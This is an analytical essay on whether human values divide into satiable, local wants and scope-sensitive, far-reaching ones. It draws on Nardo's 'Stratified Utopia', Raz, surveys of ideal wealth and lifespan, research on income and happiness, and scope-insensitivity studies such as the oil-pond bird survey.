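# Whether human values divide into local, satiable ones and far-reaching, scope-sensitive ones

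## The claim that human values come in two kinds

People want things for themselves and for those near them, such as a dry house, a few good friends, and children who turn out well. Many also want things for the world at large, such as less suffering, whoever the sufferers are. Some writers on ethics and the long-run future hold that these wants differ in kind as well as in object. They think that a modest amount of the right things satisfies the first kind, and that more adds little or nothing. They think the second kind has no such limit, so if relieving a million people of pain is good, relieving two million is about twice as good, and so on however large the number gets.

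If the claim is right, the two kinds of value conflict less as a person's resources grow. A parent with a thousand pounds to spare must choose between the school trip and the famine appeal. Someone with an enormous fortune could pay for everything they want for their family with a small fraction of it and give nearly all the rest to strangers, at almost no loss on either side. But this depends on facts about people's values that need checking. It isn't obvious that local wants can be fully satisfied. Even if they can, the division between satiable and insatiable wants may not match the division between local and far-reaching ones.

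### Nardo's mundane and exotic values

The clearest recent statement of the claim is Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong on 21 October 2025. Nardo uses himself as the example. His "mundane" values include partying at the weekend, being admired by his peers, not making a fool of himself, raising children, and finishing the essay. His "exotic" values include maximising total wellbeing, achieving "The Good", and the beatific vision, which in Christian theology is the direct sight of God. The lists are half joking, but they show the difference between a goal that can be completed, such as finishing an essay, and one that can always be taken further, such as maximising total wellbeing.

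He then names four properties on which the two groups differ:

| Property | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Full at quantities on a human scale | Rise in proportion to resources and never fill up |
| Time | The near future counts for more than the far future | All times count equally |
| Substrate | The physical stuff matters | Only the pattern of computation matters, whatever runs it |
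| Causal reach | Concern what ordinary cause and effect can reach | Take in cooperation with distant civilisations that nobody here will ever meet |

The last two rows, on substrate and causal reach, need explaining. Someone with a substrate-specific attachment to a village would not accept a perfect simulation as a replacement, while someone who cares only about the computation would see no difference. Some decision theorists think that two parties who can never exchange a signal may still have reason to cooperate, because if they reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Few people have heard of this idea, let alone hold values that depend on it, so the row on causal reach is there mainly to show how far the exotic end extends.

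Nardo writes that "empirically certain properties cluster together", but he does not argue that any of these properties implies another. When a reader objected, he replied that his claim concerns the values humans actually hold and could have been otherwise. One exception or a few good examples therefore can't settle it. We would need to know roughly how common exceptions are, and the reader called much the same question the main interesting one.

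The evidence in *Stratified Utopia* is introspective. Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than he thought, or a tenth of the size, and finds that the part of him that likes weekend parties is neither pleased nor saddened. He also gives a reason to distrust the exercise. Psychologists distinguish a concrete way of thinking, which people use for things close to them, from an abstract way, which they use for things far off. "The universe" prompts abstract thinking, whereas the taste for parties operates in concrete situations. If he were actually offered distant resources, he might find that he wanted them.

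The essay uses this clustering to describe a "stratified utopia", a future in which resources near Earth in space and time go to mundane values, and the distant galaxies and the far future go to exotic ones. Nardo thinks each side could get 99% of what it wants, and a small bargaining model in a footnote gives the same division. He gives such a future only about a 5% chance, and gives only a 45% chance to the premise that the two kinds of value will still be best served by different resources when those resources are divided. That 45% is about future values, so he could be much more confident that the two kinds differ in this way now.

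### Raz on principles that can be met

The political and legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a related distinction between principles four decades earlier, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (Huseby 2017) quotes a passage in which he calls a principle satiable if its demands "can be perfectly met". Once such a principle has been completely met, nothing could satisfy it to a higher degree, whereas an insatiable principle always leaves room for more. *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* (Edward 2022) reports that Raz contrasted the principle that one should make people happy with the principle that one should maximise pleasure. The first is satiable because a person can simply be happy, but the second is insatiable because there could always be more pleasure. Raz thought the utilitarian tradition had gone wrong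 by treating the first principle as if it were the second.

Raz went much further than Nardo, who gives both kinds of value a place in the same person and looks for an arrangement that suits both. Raz wrote that the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are "all diminishing and satiable principles", which leaves no place there for insatiable ones. His view therefore gives good support to the claim that the distinction is real, but little to the claim that a person's deepest values include both kinds.

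Edward thinks Raz cannot consistently hold that fundamental principles are satiable. The obvious ground for that view, Edward argues, is that people ought to do only what they can do, and Raz gave up that ground in later work. Raz considered a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two, but not all five. He held that there is reason to save all five, and that saving three comes closer to complying with that reason than saving two. Edward concludes that because Raz accepts reasons to do the impossible, he cannot rule out insatiable principles.

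This counts against one argument for Raz's conclusion, which Edward supplies on his behalf, but not against the distinction itself. The distinction depends on whether a value has a point at which it is completely met, regardless of whether a given person can reach it. "Save everyone who is drowning" is completely met when all five swimmers are saved, even if this lifeguard will never save them all. "Maximise pleasure" has no such point for anyone.

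Huseby draws a further distinction in examining the work of Liam Shields, a political philosopher who defends a version of sufficientarianism (roughly, the view that justice especially requires that people have enough). Shields adopted Raz's idea, and Huseby points out that "satiable" might describe either a principle or the good it concerns. A principle of sufficiency is satiable whatever good it concerns, since "enough is enough", but the good itself may have no upper limit. Huseby's test case is autonomy, the condition of living by one's own judgement. A person can be perfectly free from coercion, so that component of autonomy can be full, but they can always have more options and deliberate a little better. Huseby grants that at some level extra options make no practical difference to how anyone lives, and that autonomy is then full for practical purposes, though he suspects the level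 is very high.

He also considers someone who is perfectly nourished and who would, in an imaginary case, get a nice tan from extra vitamin D. The extra vitamin D serves a different value, since it gives that person a tan but no more nourishment. Anyone sorting values has to watch for this, because money, time and attention serve nearly every value. A person who still wants money after paying for a bus ticket has not shown that the wish to catch the bus is insatiable. The idea that a good can itself be satiable has since become a topic of its own in the debate about sufficiency. Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, treats "value-satiability sufficientarianism" as a distinctive version of sufficientarianism.

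People can also stop seeking more for reasons unrelated to whether a value is satiated. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2014) discusses theories on which an agent need not bring about the best outcome and may settle for one that is good enough, meaning either above some fixed level of goodness or reasonably near the best the agent could do. Both versions are rules about choosing, so someone who takes the first decent flat on offer may agree that the next one would have been better. Their behaviour looks the same as that of someone for whom all decent flats are equally good, but only the second person has a value that is satiated.

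### Four shapes a value can have

Nardo uses "value" for a person's whole outlook, including their beliefs about what exists, their rules of conduct and their views about how their own values ought to change. Testing whether a value has a limit requires a narrower concept, the value function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is according to one value or one person. The marginal value of a thing is what one more unit of it adds to that number.

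The numbers need an account of what it means for one outcome to be twice as good as another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how good the future could be, defines this using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as a lesser one if a 50-50 gamble between the better future and near-term extinction is better than the certainty of the lesser one. Extinction is zero on this scale, and the odds a person ought to accept determine the distances between outcomes. The essay notes that not every reasonable moral view allows such comparisons, but a wide variety do, including some that don't judge acts by their consequences alone.

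Four simple functions cover the main possibilities. Here *n* is the number of units of whatever the value concerns:

| Shape | Rule | 1 unit | 10 units | 1,000 units | 10 billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | min(*n*/10, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded but never full | *n*/(*n* + 10) | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999999999 |
| Diminishing without a ceiling | log₁₀(1 + *n*) | 0.30 | 1.04 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
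| Linear | *n* | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. Multiplying a whole row by a constant doesn't change its shape, so the 10 billion at the end of the linear row does not show that the linear value matters more than the capped one. Comparing one row with another requires a common scale, and choosing that scale, which philosophers call normalisation, is a separate problem.

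The capped function rises by a tenth with each unit up to the tenth and then stays at 1. The second function slows down from the start and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. It is easy to confuse with the logarithm, because in both each unit adds less than the one before, but they differ greatly at large amounts. Going from 10 billion units to 20 billion adds about half a billionth to the second function but 0.30 to the logarithm, as much as the first unit added. Doubling any large amount adds the same 0.30 to the logarithm. The logarithm also has no upper limit, so it can reach a score of 20, though that takes about 10²⁰ units.

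Diminishing value doesn't imply bounded value, or the reverse. The logarithm diminishes without a bound, while the capped function is bounded even though its first ten units are each worth the same. Suppose the choice is between ten units for certain and an even chance of 1,000 units or none. The certain ten units have the higher expected value under the capped function (1 against 0.5) and, narrowly, under the bounded function that never reaches its limit (0.5 against 0.495). The gamble has the higher expected value under the logarithm (1.50 against 1.04) and the linear function (500 against 10). A person who says "more matters less and less to me" could therefore choose either option.

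A value is bounded if it has a ceiling that no amount of what is valued can exceed. A value is satiable if some modest, finite amount meets it fully or almost fully, so every satiable value is also bounded. A value is scope-sensitive if it keeps rising roughly in proportion to the amount, as a linear function does exactly. A logarithmic value is neither satiable nor scope-sensitive, which complicates any claim that values come in exactly two kinds, because many ordinary wants might be logarithmic.

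A value with a very high ceiling is also hard to distinguish from one with no ceiling. If we replace the 10 in the second rule with a million billion, the value is half full only at a million billion units. Over the first ten billion units, the function then departs from a straight line by about one part in a hundred thousand, which is too little to detect in anyone's choices. Evidence that a person's concern rises steadily with the numbers, over the range people have experienced, therefore cannot show that it rises without limit. It can show that the value is not satiable, which is more useful for most purposes.

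The distinction also depends heavily on what one counts, since a thousand is a modest number of pounds but a large number of children. Total wellbeing is linear in wellbeing by definition, but in *Stratified Utopia* exotic values are linear in *resources*. For total wellbeing to be linear in resources, a second galaxy must yield as much wellbeing as the first. It may well do so, since galaxies are plentiful and much alike, but this is a separate assumption.

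A case in Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how much the shape of a value matters. Their "common-sense utopia" is a future with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, with war gone and Earth restored. On an easygoing liberal view, which asks for little beyond abundance and freedom, that future has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. But if value grows in proportion to scale, a future of flourishing across a galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than one that never leaves the solar system. So the same future may rank near the top on one view and very close to the bottom on another, and the people living in it need not notice anything missing.

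### What shape leaves open

Only one of Nardo's four properties, scope, concerns a value's shape. The other three concern what the value counts. This is its reach, meaning the range of people, places and times it covers. A local value concerns particular people, places or times, usually those near its holder, while a far-reaching value concerns a kind of thing wherever and whenever it occurs. A value needs both a reach and a shape to score anything. The reach determines which units to count and the shape converts the count into a score, so the arithmetic doesn't require a value with a short reach to have a low ceiling.

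A woman might want as many oaks as possible in the valley where she grew up but not care about oaks in the next valley. Each additional oak in her valley pleases her as much as the last, so her value is linear there. If she learned that the universe is ten times larger than she thought, she would be indifferent, like Nardo's party-goer, even though her desire for oaks is far from satisfied. Indifference to the size of the cosmos can come from a value that is satiated or from one that is local, and Nardo's thought experiment cannot distinguish the two. Finding out how a value changes with amount requires adding more in the same place, while finding out how far it reaches requires moving the same amount farther away.

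Nardo does not address this gap. He classifies resources as near or far in space, time, substrate and causation, and concludes that mundane values favor the near ones. His four properties of values match this list, except that scope replaces space. But if ten units of a resource satisfy a value, ten units in another galaxy satisfy it equally well, unless the value is also local. Satiability therefore explains why a mundane value needs few resources, but not why it needs them nearby, which only locality explains. Nardo probably took this step for granted because parties, peers and children are already in particular places. In an appendix, he acknowledges that his own mundane values seem "longtermist in some sense" without being scope-sensitive, so even his main example does not fall on the same side for all four properties.

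It makes sense to test how values respond to quantity before testing how they respond to distance, since people have long experience of getting more of something but very little experience with things in other galaxies. The first questions are whether personal wants can really be satisfied and whether concern for other people grows in step with their number. The next is whether the satiable values are in fact the local ones. After that come the choices of a person who holds both kinds of value and must divide a fixed stock of resources between them, then choose between uncertain prospects, where small chances of enormous amounts begin to matter. The last questions are whether a value's ceiling still matters in a universe that may be vast or infinite, and whether someone who thought long and carefully about their values would still hold them in these two forms.

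## How to tell whether a personal want has a limit

The idea that some wants have a limit and others don't is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught around 300 BC. In the fifteenth of his *Principal Doctrines*, he wrote that "Nature's wealth has its bounds and is easy to procure", while the wealth of "vain fancies" has no end. In the twenty-ninth, he sorted desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are neither and come only from empty opinion. Bread ends anyone's hunger, but it's hard to say how much fame would be enough for someone who believes they must be famous, because the belief doesn't specify an amount.

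In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only if meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He thought the relative needs might well be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. He thought the absolute needs might reach their limit sooner than people expected, in the sense that people would prefer to put their further energies into something other than economic ends.

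Both men used the source of a want to predict whether it has a limit, and neither tried to find the limit in a particular person. But Keynes's account of a satisfied need suggests that we can find it by looking at what the person would still give up to get more.

### What a person would give up for one more

A personal want has a limit if there is a point at which the person would give up nothing for one more unit of what they want. Finding that point requires naming the unit and asking what the next one is worth to the person.

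A personal want has a limit if, beyond some amount, the person would give up almost nothing for more. A man who likes eating out might pay forty pounds and walk two miles in the rain for his first restaurant dinner of the week, but pay only ten pounds for his third. He would not cross the road for a sixth, so his want has a limit of about five dinners a week. Asking whether he would like another would not reveal this limit, because people say yes to free things they barely care about. The dinner must also be one he can't sell, save or give away, or his answer will depend on other wants too.

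If we count pounds spent on dinners, the same man may seem to have no limit, since there is always a better restaurant. He wants five dinners and also wants them to be good, and the second want may continue long after the first is satisfied. It also matters whether the next unit is worth nothing to him or less than nothing. If a seventh dinner would make him ill, he would pay to avoid it, so his value peaks and then falls. This want is limited too, but because more dinners would harm him rather than merely add nothing.

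The large surveys on this subject rarely ask people to trade one thing for another. Most ask how much people want, or measure how they feel at different amounts, so we have to infer what the next unit would be worth to them.

### How much money people say they want

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a test of the claim, often made in economics textbooks, that people's wants are unlimited. Bain and Renata Bongiorno, both social psychologists, asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every lottery had the same odds, so choosing a larger prize didn't reduce the chance of winning.

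In every country only a minority chose the top prize of $100 billion, from 8% to 39%. In most countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports the same pattern in two samples, one of about 2,000 people and one of nearly 6,000. Choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell until very few people chose $1 billion, then jumped at $100 billion. If people simply had different limits, we would expect the numbers to keep falling toward the top. The jump suggests that many people wanted as much as possible rather than a particular large amount.

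This is weaker evidence that most people's wants for money are satiable than it first appears. Participants who chose $10 million turned down another $99.99 billion at the same odds and at no cost. Someone who merely found the extra money worthless would have had no reason to refuse it. So these participants either thought that vast wealth would make their lives worse, which is possible, or thought they were answering a narrower question about how much money an ideal life requires.

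There is another reason to think participants were answering the narrower question. A winner of $100 billion could keep ten million and give the rest to strangers, so anyone who cares about strangers in proportion to their number had a very strong reason to choose the top prize, however modest their wants for themselves. Most participants didn't choose it, so either few people care in that way or most set that concern aside when asked about their own ideal life. We can't tell which from the survey. Those who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems, though Reynolds notes that most of them still named uses for themselves and that they cared no more about other people's welfare when asked about their values. Some of the 8% to 39% who chose it may have wanted the money for others, so the share whose *personal* wants are unlimited could be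 lower.

An amount that would be enough today may not be enough once a person has it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued this from a large American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991 and asked people which of ten goods (a second car, a holiday home, travel and so on) they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants rise as fast as possessions, so people keep wanting about two more goods than they own. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the same survey using all 11,865 respondents, because they say the earlier work had used selected groups. About a third of respondents reported no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

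Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. This limited point seems right to me, and it applies equally to Easterlin's conclusion. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a polemical account of the dispute, replies that the survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, which could buy goods not on the list, and only about half said they did. He also quotes an economics journal editor who rejected the article partly because very few economists literally believe that people can never have enough. If that editor is right, the textbook claim is weaker than it sounds, and the finding that many people have limits should not be surprising.

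### How long, how happy, how clever

Money is a means to other things, so it would be better to ask people directly how much of those things they want. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) did this with 2,392 people in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States, and then with a second sample from 27 countries. (The second sample had 6,239 people according to the paper's abstract, but 5,650 according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*.) Participants gave their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum), as well as their ideal IQ and lifespan.

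People typically wanted about 70 to 80% of the scale's maximum for each good. The median ideal IQ was around 130, which is clever but well short of genius. On average people wanted to live to 90, and the median rose only to 120 when they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. Ideals for the self were lower in places with Buddhist, Hindu or Taoist traditions, but ideals for society, such as equality of opportunity or national security, did not show this difference.

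The 0 to 100 ratings are hard to interpret because nobody knows what 100% of possible happiness would be, and two people who both answer 75 may have quite different amounts in mind. Because the scale stops at 100, it also can't distinguish people who would be content with the maximum from people who would want to go beyond it. The ratings can still show that many people don't want the most happiness they could have. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hornsey suggests that people either want some darkness mixed in with the light or rightly expect too much of a good thing to harm them. On either account, more happiness would be like the seventh dinner, making things worse by crowding out something else they value.

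Lifespan suits the test better because years are a clear unit and the question sets no upper limit. The answer of 120 is striking because the pill removes the usual reason for not wanting to grow very old. But there are reasons to doubt that 120 is a real limit, which I discuss below.

### Whether more money feels better

Another way to find how much the next unit is worth is to compare people who already have different amounts. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey to study emotional well-being, or how people feel from day to day rather than how they judge their lives as a whole. They reported that it rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who prompted people on their smartphones to report how they felt at that moment, found no levelling off.

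Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). The data included about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Average happiness rose in line with the logarithm of income, with no ceiling over the incomes in the sample. The gains were small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale in households on $250,000 than in households on $15,000, or a little more than one point for each doubling of income. If the pattern continued, another five points would take an income of about $4 million, far above the top bracket in the data.

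Happy and unhappy people differed in a way the average did not show. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile it barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The plateau in these data is therefore limited to the least happy 15 to 20%.

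Killingsworth and colleagues attribute the plateau that Kahneman and Deaton saw for everyone to the survey questions. Gallup had asked yes-or-no questions about whether a person had felt happy, smiled a lot or worried the day before. People with high incomes already averaged 89% of a perfect score on the positive items, so the survey had little room to record further gains even if their feelings kept improving. Anyone who finds a limit in a person's wants should check whether the questionnaire could have recorded anything higher.

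The joint paper had fixed the dividing line at $100,000 in advance. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead estimated it from the data, trying different positions and keeping the one at which two straight lines fitted best. That line fell between $175,000 and $250,000, and above it the relationship between income and well-being was flat for happy and unhappy people alike. Most people never reach this plateau; only a little over 9% of the sample reported $250,000 or more. The flat part also rests on few data points, because the survey grouped incomes into 15 brackets and only three lie above Bennedsen's line. He says more research is needed before anyone can draw a firm conclusion.

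The most direct challenge to the idea that happiness levels off at a modest income comes from research on richer people. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy groups, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. The wealthy were considerably happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the gap between them and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. But Killingsworth published the study himself, without peer review, according to Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise*. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also notes that the comparison uses life satisfaction because nobody had asked the wealthy groups about their feelings from moment to moment. Life satisfaction may well keep rising after daily feelings stop improving.

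Even that is in dispute. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, an analysis of five surveys, reports that income stops raising life satisfaction at €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the United Kingdom. In Australia and the United States, it found only a partial levelling off at higher incomes. I don't see how to reconcile these figures with Killingsworth's, unless the results vary a good deal by country and method.

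All these studies compare different people, and cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful. Lotteries come closer to showing what money itself does. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared large-prize winners with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign of the effect wearing off. So more money does seem to cause a lasting rise in life satisfaction.

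A logarithmic curve can come from wants that each have a limit. Suppose someone has a long list of wants, each of which is either met or not, and all of which count equally. The first costs $10,000 a year, the next takes the total to $20,000, the next to $40,000, and so on. Then every doubling of income meets one more want, and the person's total score rises with the logarithm of income. The income studies can't distinguish this person from someone with a single want that has no limit. They give fair evidence that extra money matters less to people as they get more of it, but rather poor evidence about whether any particular want has a limit, so for that we have to ask about the want itself.

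### Three ways to misread the answer

Even when we ask about the want itself, it's easy to pick the wrong unit. Hunger clearly has a limit, since three meals will satisfy it for the day, but it comes back tomorrow. If we score each day from 0 to 1 by how well the person has eaten, and add up the days, then a life of 10,000 days (about 27 years) with enough to eat scores 10,000, and a life of 10 million days (about 27,000 years) scores 10 million. The want is capped within each day but linear in the number of days. If someone reports that they never want a fourth meal, we learn about the daily cap but not about whether the total keeps growing with more days.

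A want that recurs every day need not be alarmingly greedy. Three meals a day for ten million days is 30 million meals, roughly what the world's present population eats in two minutes. One person's recurring wants stay small for a very long time, because they require a long life far more than they require resources at any one moment. But if the person adds up the value of the days, it is harder to say that a modest amount satisfies their private wants. Many people may not add up their days this way. One test is whether they would accept a life half as good but a thousand times as long. Someone who adds up the days should accept at once, since 10 million days at half value score 5 million, while 10,000 days at full value score only 10,000. Someone who cares instead about having a complete and well-shaped life might see no gain in the longer one.

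The opposite error is to see a limit in a want that is unsatisfied but that more money can't help satisfy. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappiness that remains above an income of $100,000 may come from heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression, which a higher income does not relieve. A widow on $150,000 a year may be no happier on $300,000, so her want looks satisfied if we measure it in dollars. But she might give up everything she owns for one more year with her husband. When extra money stops making someone happier, that is evidence of a satisfied want only if the money could have bought more of what the person wanted.

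What people can imagine may also limit their answers. Most people have some idea of what they would do with $5 million, such as paying off the house, helping their children, or stopping work. Few know what they would do with $50 billion, so they may choose the smaller sum because they understand it. Similarly, people who answer 120 years may be thinking of a long human life and adding a bit. Hornsey and colleagues' participants may also have pictured a pill that only they had taken, and stopped at 120 to avoid outliving everyone they loved rather than because they would have had enough of living.

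One test is to ask people again when they reach the supposed limit. A woman who says today that 120 years would be plenty may find on her 119th birthday, still in good health, that she would like another year. If she would say the same at 120 and at 121, her first answer was a poor forecast. We can't run this test with lifespans, but we can with money, and the rich seldom seem to behave as if they had reached their limit. This is only weak evidence that the want for comfort has no limit, since much of what the rich go on pursuing may be something else.

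### Rank

Some personal wants are for more than other people have. These are Keynes's relative needs, and they are the hardest case for the view that private wants are modest. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called the goods that serve them positional goods, meaning that their worth to their owner depends on how they compare with what others have, or on others not having them. For example, a degree that puts its holder ahead of other applicants is worth less once the others have one too. Economic growth can't satisfy such wants for everyone. Even if it gives everyone a warm house, only one household can have the best house in the street.

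Many people say they would give up a lot for rank. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their potential purchasing power to be ahead. The preference for being ahead was strongest for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor and weakest for holiday time. People seem to want holidays mostly for their own sake, whereas being good-looking is hard to separate from being better-looking than others.

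Some evidence suggests the same division in how people feel. *Income and Well-Being*, a study of Chinese data, found that people with higher incomes were happier, more satisfied and less troubled by negative emotion. People in richer counties were also less troubled than people in poorer ones, but they were no happier or more satisfied. The researchers infer that happiness goes with relative income, while enough money in absolute terms eases hunger and cold, which hurt whatever the neighbours have. This is very close to Keynes's distinction, though comparing counties is a crude way to separate the effects of relative and absolute income.

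Whether a want for rank has a limit depends on the unit used to measure it. It has a limit when measured in places, because a runner can't finish higher than first. It may have no limit when measured in resources, because the amount needed to be first depends on what rivals do. Suppose two collectors each want the larger collection, and they take turns making their own a tenth larger than the other's. If the first collection has 100 pieces, the larger one has about 11,700 after fifty turns, but its owner is still ahead by only a tenth. Some people want to be ahead by as much as possible, and that want has no limit even when measured by the size of the lead.

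This matters for the claim that private wants leave most resources free for other uses. If everything near Earth already has an owner, someone determined to outrank their neighbours would have a motive to go after distant galaxies, just as a person who cares about total wellbeing would. Nardo raises this worry and gives two reasons why it may be minor. One is that status depends on the price of what people own rather than its total mass. Since distant resources would be plentiful and cheap per unit, he expects competition to concentrate on scarce things nearby. I find this only partly convincing. People are impressed by the total price of what someone owns, and a billion cheap galaxies might be worth more than any house on Earth, especially if people with far-reaching values are bidding for them.

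His other reason is that a race for rank wastes resources. Both sides use more and end up with the rank they started with, so both would gain from an agreement to stop. He thinks most ways of dividing resources would prevent the race and only war or an uncoordinated market might allow it. Even in a market, the rivals have a motive to agree. This seems the better of the two arguments, but the motive is weaker than it sounds. The two collectors would both be better off if they had stopped at 100 and 110 pieces, but the one with 100 would have had to accept second place.

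## How to tell whether concern for others grows with the numbers

If someone wouldn't make even a small effort to get a sixth restaurant dinner, he has had enough dinners. We can test his concern for others in the same way, by asking what he would give up to help more people or animals. Suppose we ask what he would give up to spare a thousand strangers some harm, and then what he would give up to spare ten thousand. If his concern is scope-sensitive, he values the second outcome about ten times as much as the first. If it is satiable and a thousand is already enough to satisfy it, he values the two nearly the same.

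Economists call this comparison a scope test. They came to it through contingent valuation, which estimates the money value of things nobody buys by asking people in a survey what they would pay. Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation* that people may be willing to give something up to protect a wilderness that neither they nor perhaps anyone else will visit, and that their purchases don't reveal this. The method became very important after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, because such values could then form part of the damages an oil company had to pay. Much of the best-known evidence comes from the resulting dispute, in which researchers on each side were paid by a party with an interest in the answer.

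Researchers can run a scope test by showing each person one quantity and comparing groups, or by showing every person several quantities. The two designs give rather different results.

### Birds in oil ponds

In 1991 the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues, working for Exxon, surveyed about 1,200 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. Ducks, geese and cranes were dying in large numbers in the southwestern United States after landing on open ponds of waste oil, and the shoppers read about a rule that would make companies cover the ponds with wire nets. One group read that the nets would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Each person wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets.

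After the researchers removed protest answers and implausibly large ones, the averages were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

Someone who cares equally about every bird may pay less than a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many, because each dollar matters more as the household has fewer left. But this effect is small at these sums. If a household on $50,000 a year values money logarithmically and every bird equally, and would pay $80 for 2,000 birds, it would pay about $794 for 20,000 and about $7,400 for 200,000, far more than the shoppers' $88.

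Other surveys have found more response to size. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scope Insensitivity*, a short essay that cites the bird study as its main example, mentions one about chlorinated drinking water. Raising the yearly risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per thousand people raised the average payment from $3.78 to $15.23. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives figures from a survey about wilderness in four Rocky Mountain states, in which people would pay $28.54 to protect one large area and $78.90 to protect all 57. The one area had about a tenth of the total acreage. (Yudkowsky, citing other work, puts the increase for 57 areas at only 28%.)

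| What people priced | Size multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Payment multiplied by, per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved | 100 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Risk in drinking water | about 600 | 4.0 | 1.65 |
| Wilderness protected | about 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If concern grew linearly, the number in the last column would be close to 10, at least while the sums were small relative to a person's income. Yudkowsky summarizes the usual finding as a logarithmic relationship, in which the payment rises by a fixed amount each time the problem grows by a given factor. Taken literally, this would mean that most people's concern for strangers is neither satiable nor scope-sensitive, much like the average relation between income and happiness.

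The wrong unit can mislead here, as it can with dinners. The bird questionnaire also described its three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. The shares differ a hundredfold, as the numbers do, but the wording obscures this, and a respondent who thinks about the share of birds at risk might reasonably treat all three as tiny. There is other evidence that people count in shares. A health programme for Rwandan refugees won far more support when it would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 (41%) than in a camp of 250,000 (under 2%). Someone who considered only the share saved would be about as pleased by saving 100,000 lives in the larger camp (40%) as by saving 4,500 in the smaller one.

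A concern of this kind has a limit for each problem, because nobody can solve more than all of it. It could still grow with the number of problems, just as hunger can be satisfied each day but returns the next. Some people who preferred the smaller camp may also have been judging the programme's quality. They may have thought that a method that saves two people in five would do more good in the larger camp.

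### Paying for the birds or for the satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the sense of having done something worthy, and that a small good cause provides nearly as much of it as a large one. If so, the bird study measured the shoppers' wish to feel decent, a personal want that is quickly satisfied, and it provides little evidence of how much they cared about birds.

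The evidence came from a telephone survey of 218 people around Vancouver. One group said how much they would pay for a long list of environmental services that included disaster preparedness, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that portion should go to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third was asked only about the equipment and staff. The groups gave similar average amounts for the first item they were asked about: $136, $152 and $123, respectively. But the first group, which came to the rescue equipment and staff last, allotted them an average of only $14.

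Carson replies that ordinary economics predicts such a fall. Someone who has just paid for a large package has less money left, and may see less need for one more item. He also doubts that the first group knew what they were pricing, because the interviewer only briefly mentioned the disaster programme to them but described it at length to the second group. The basic pattern is also open to dispute. The third group's median was $25, half that of the other two, which Carson counts as sensitivity to size. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, reports that a statistical test found no difference between the medians. With about 70 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

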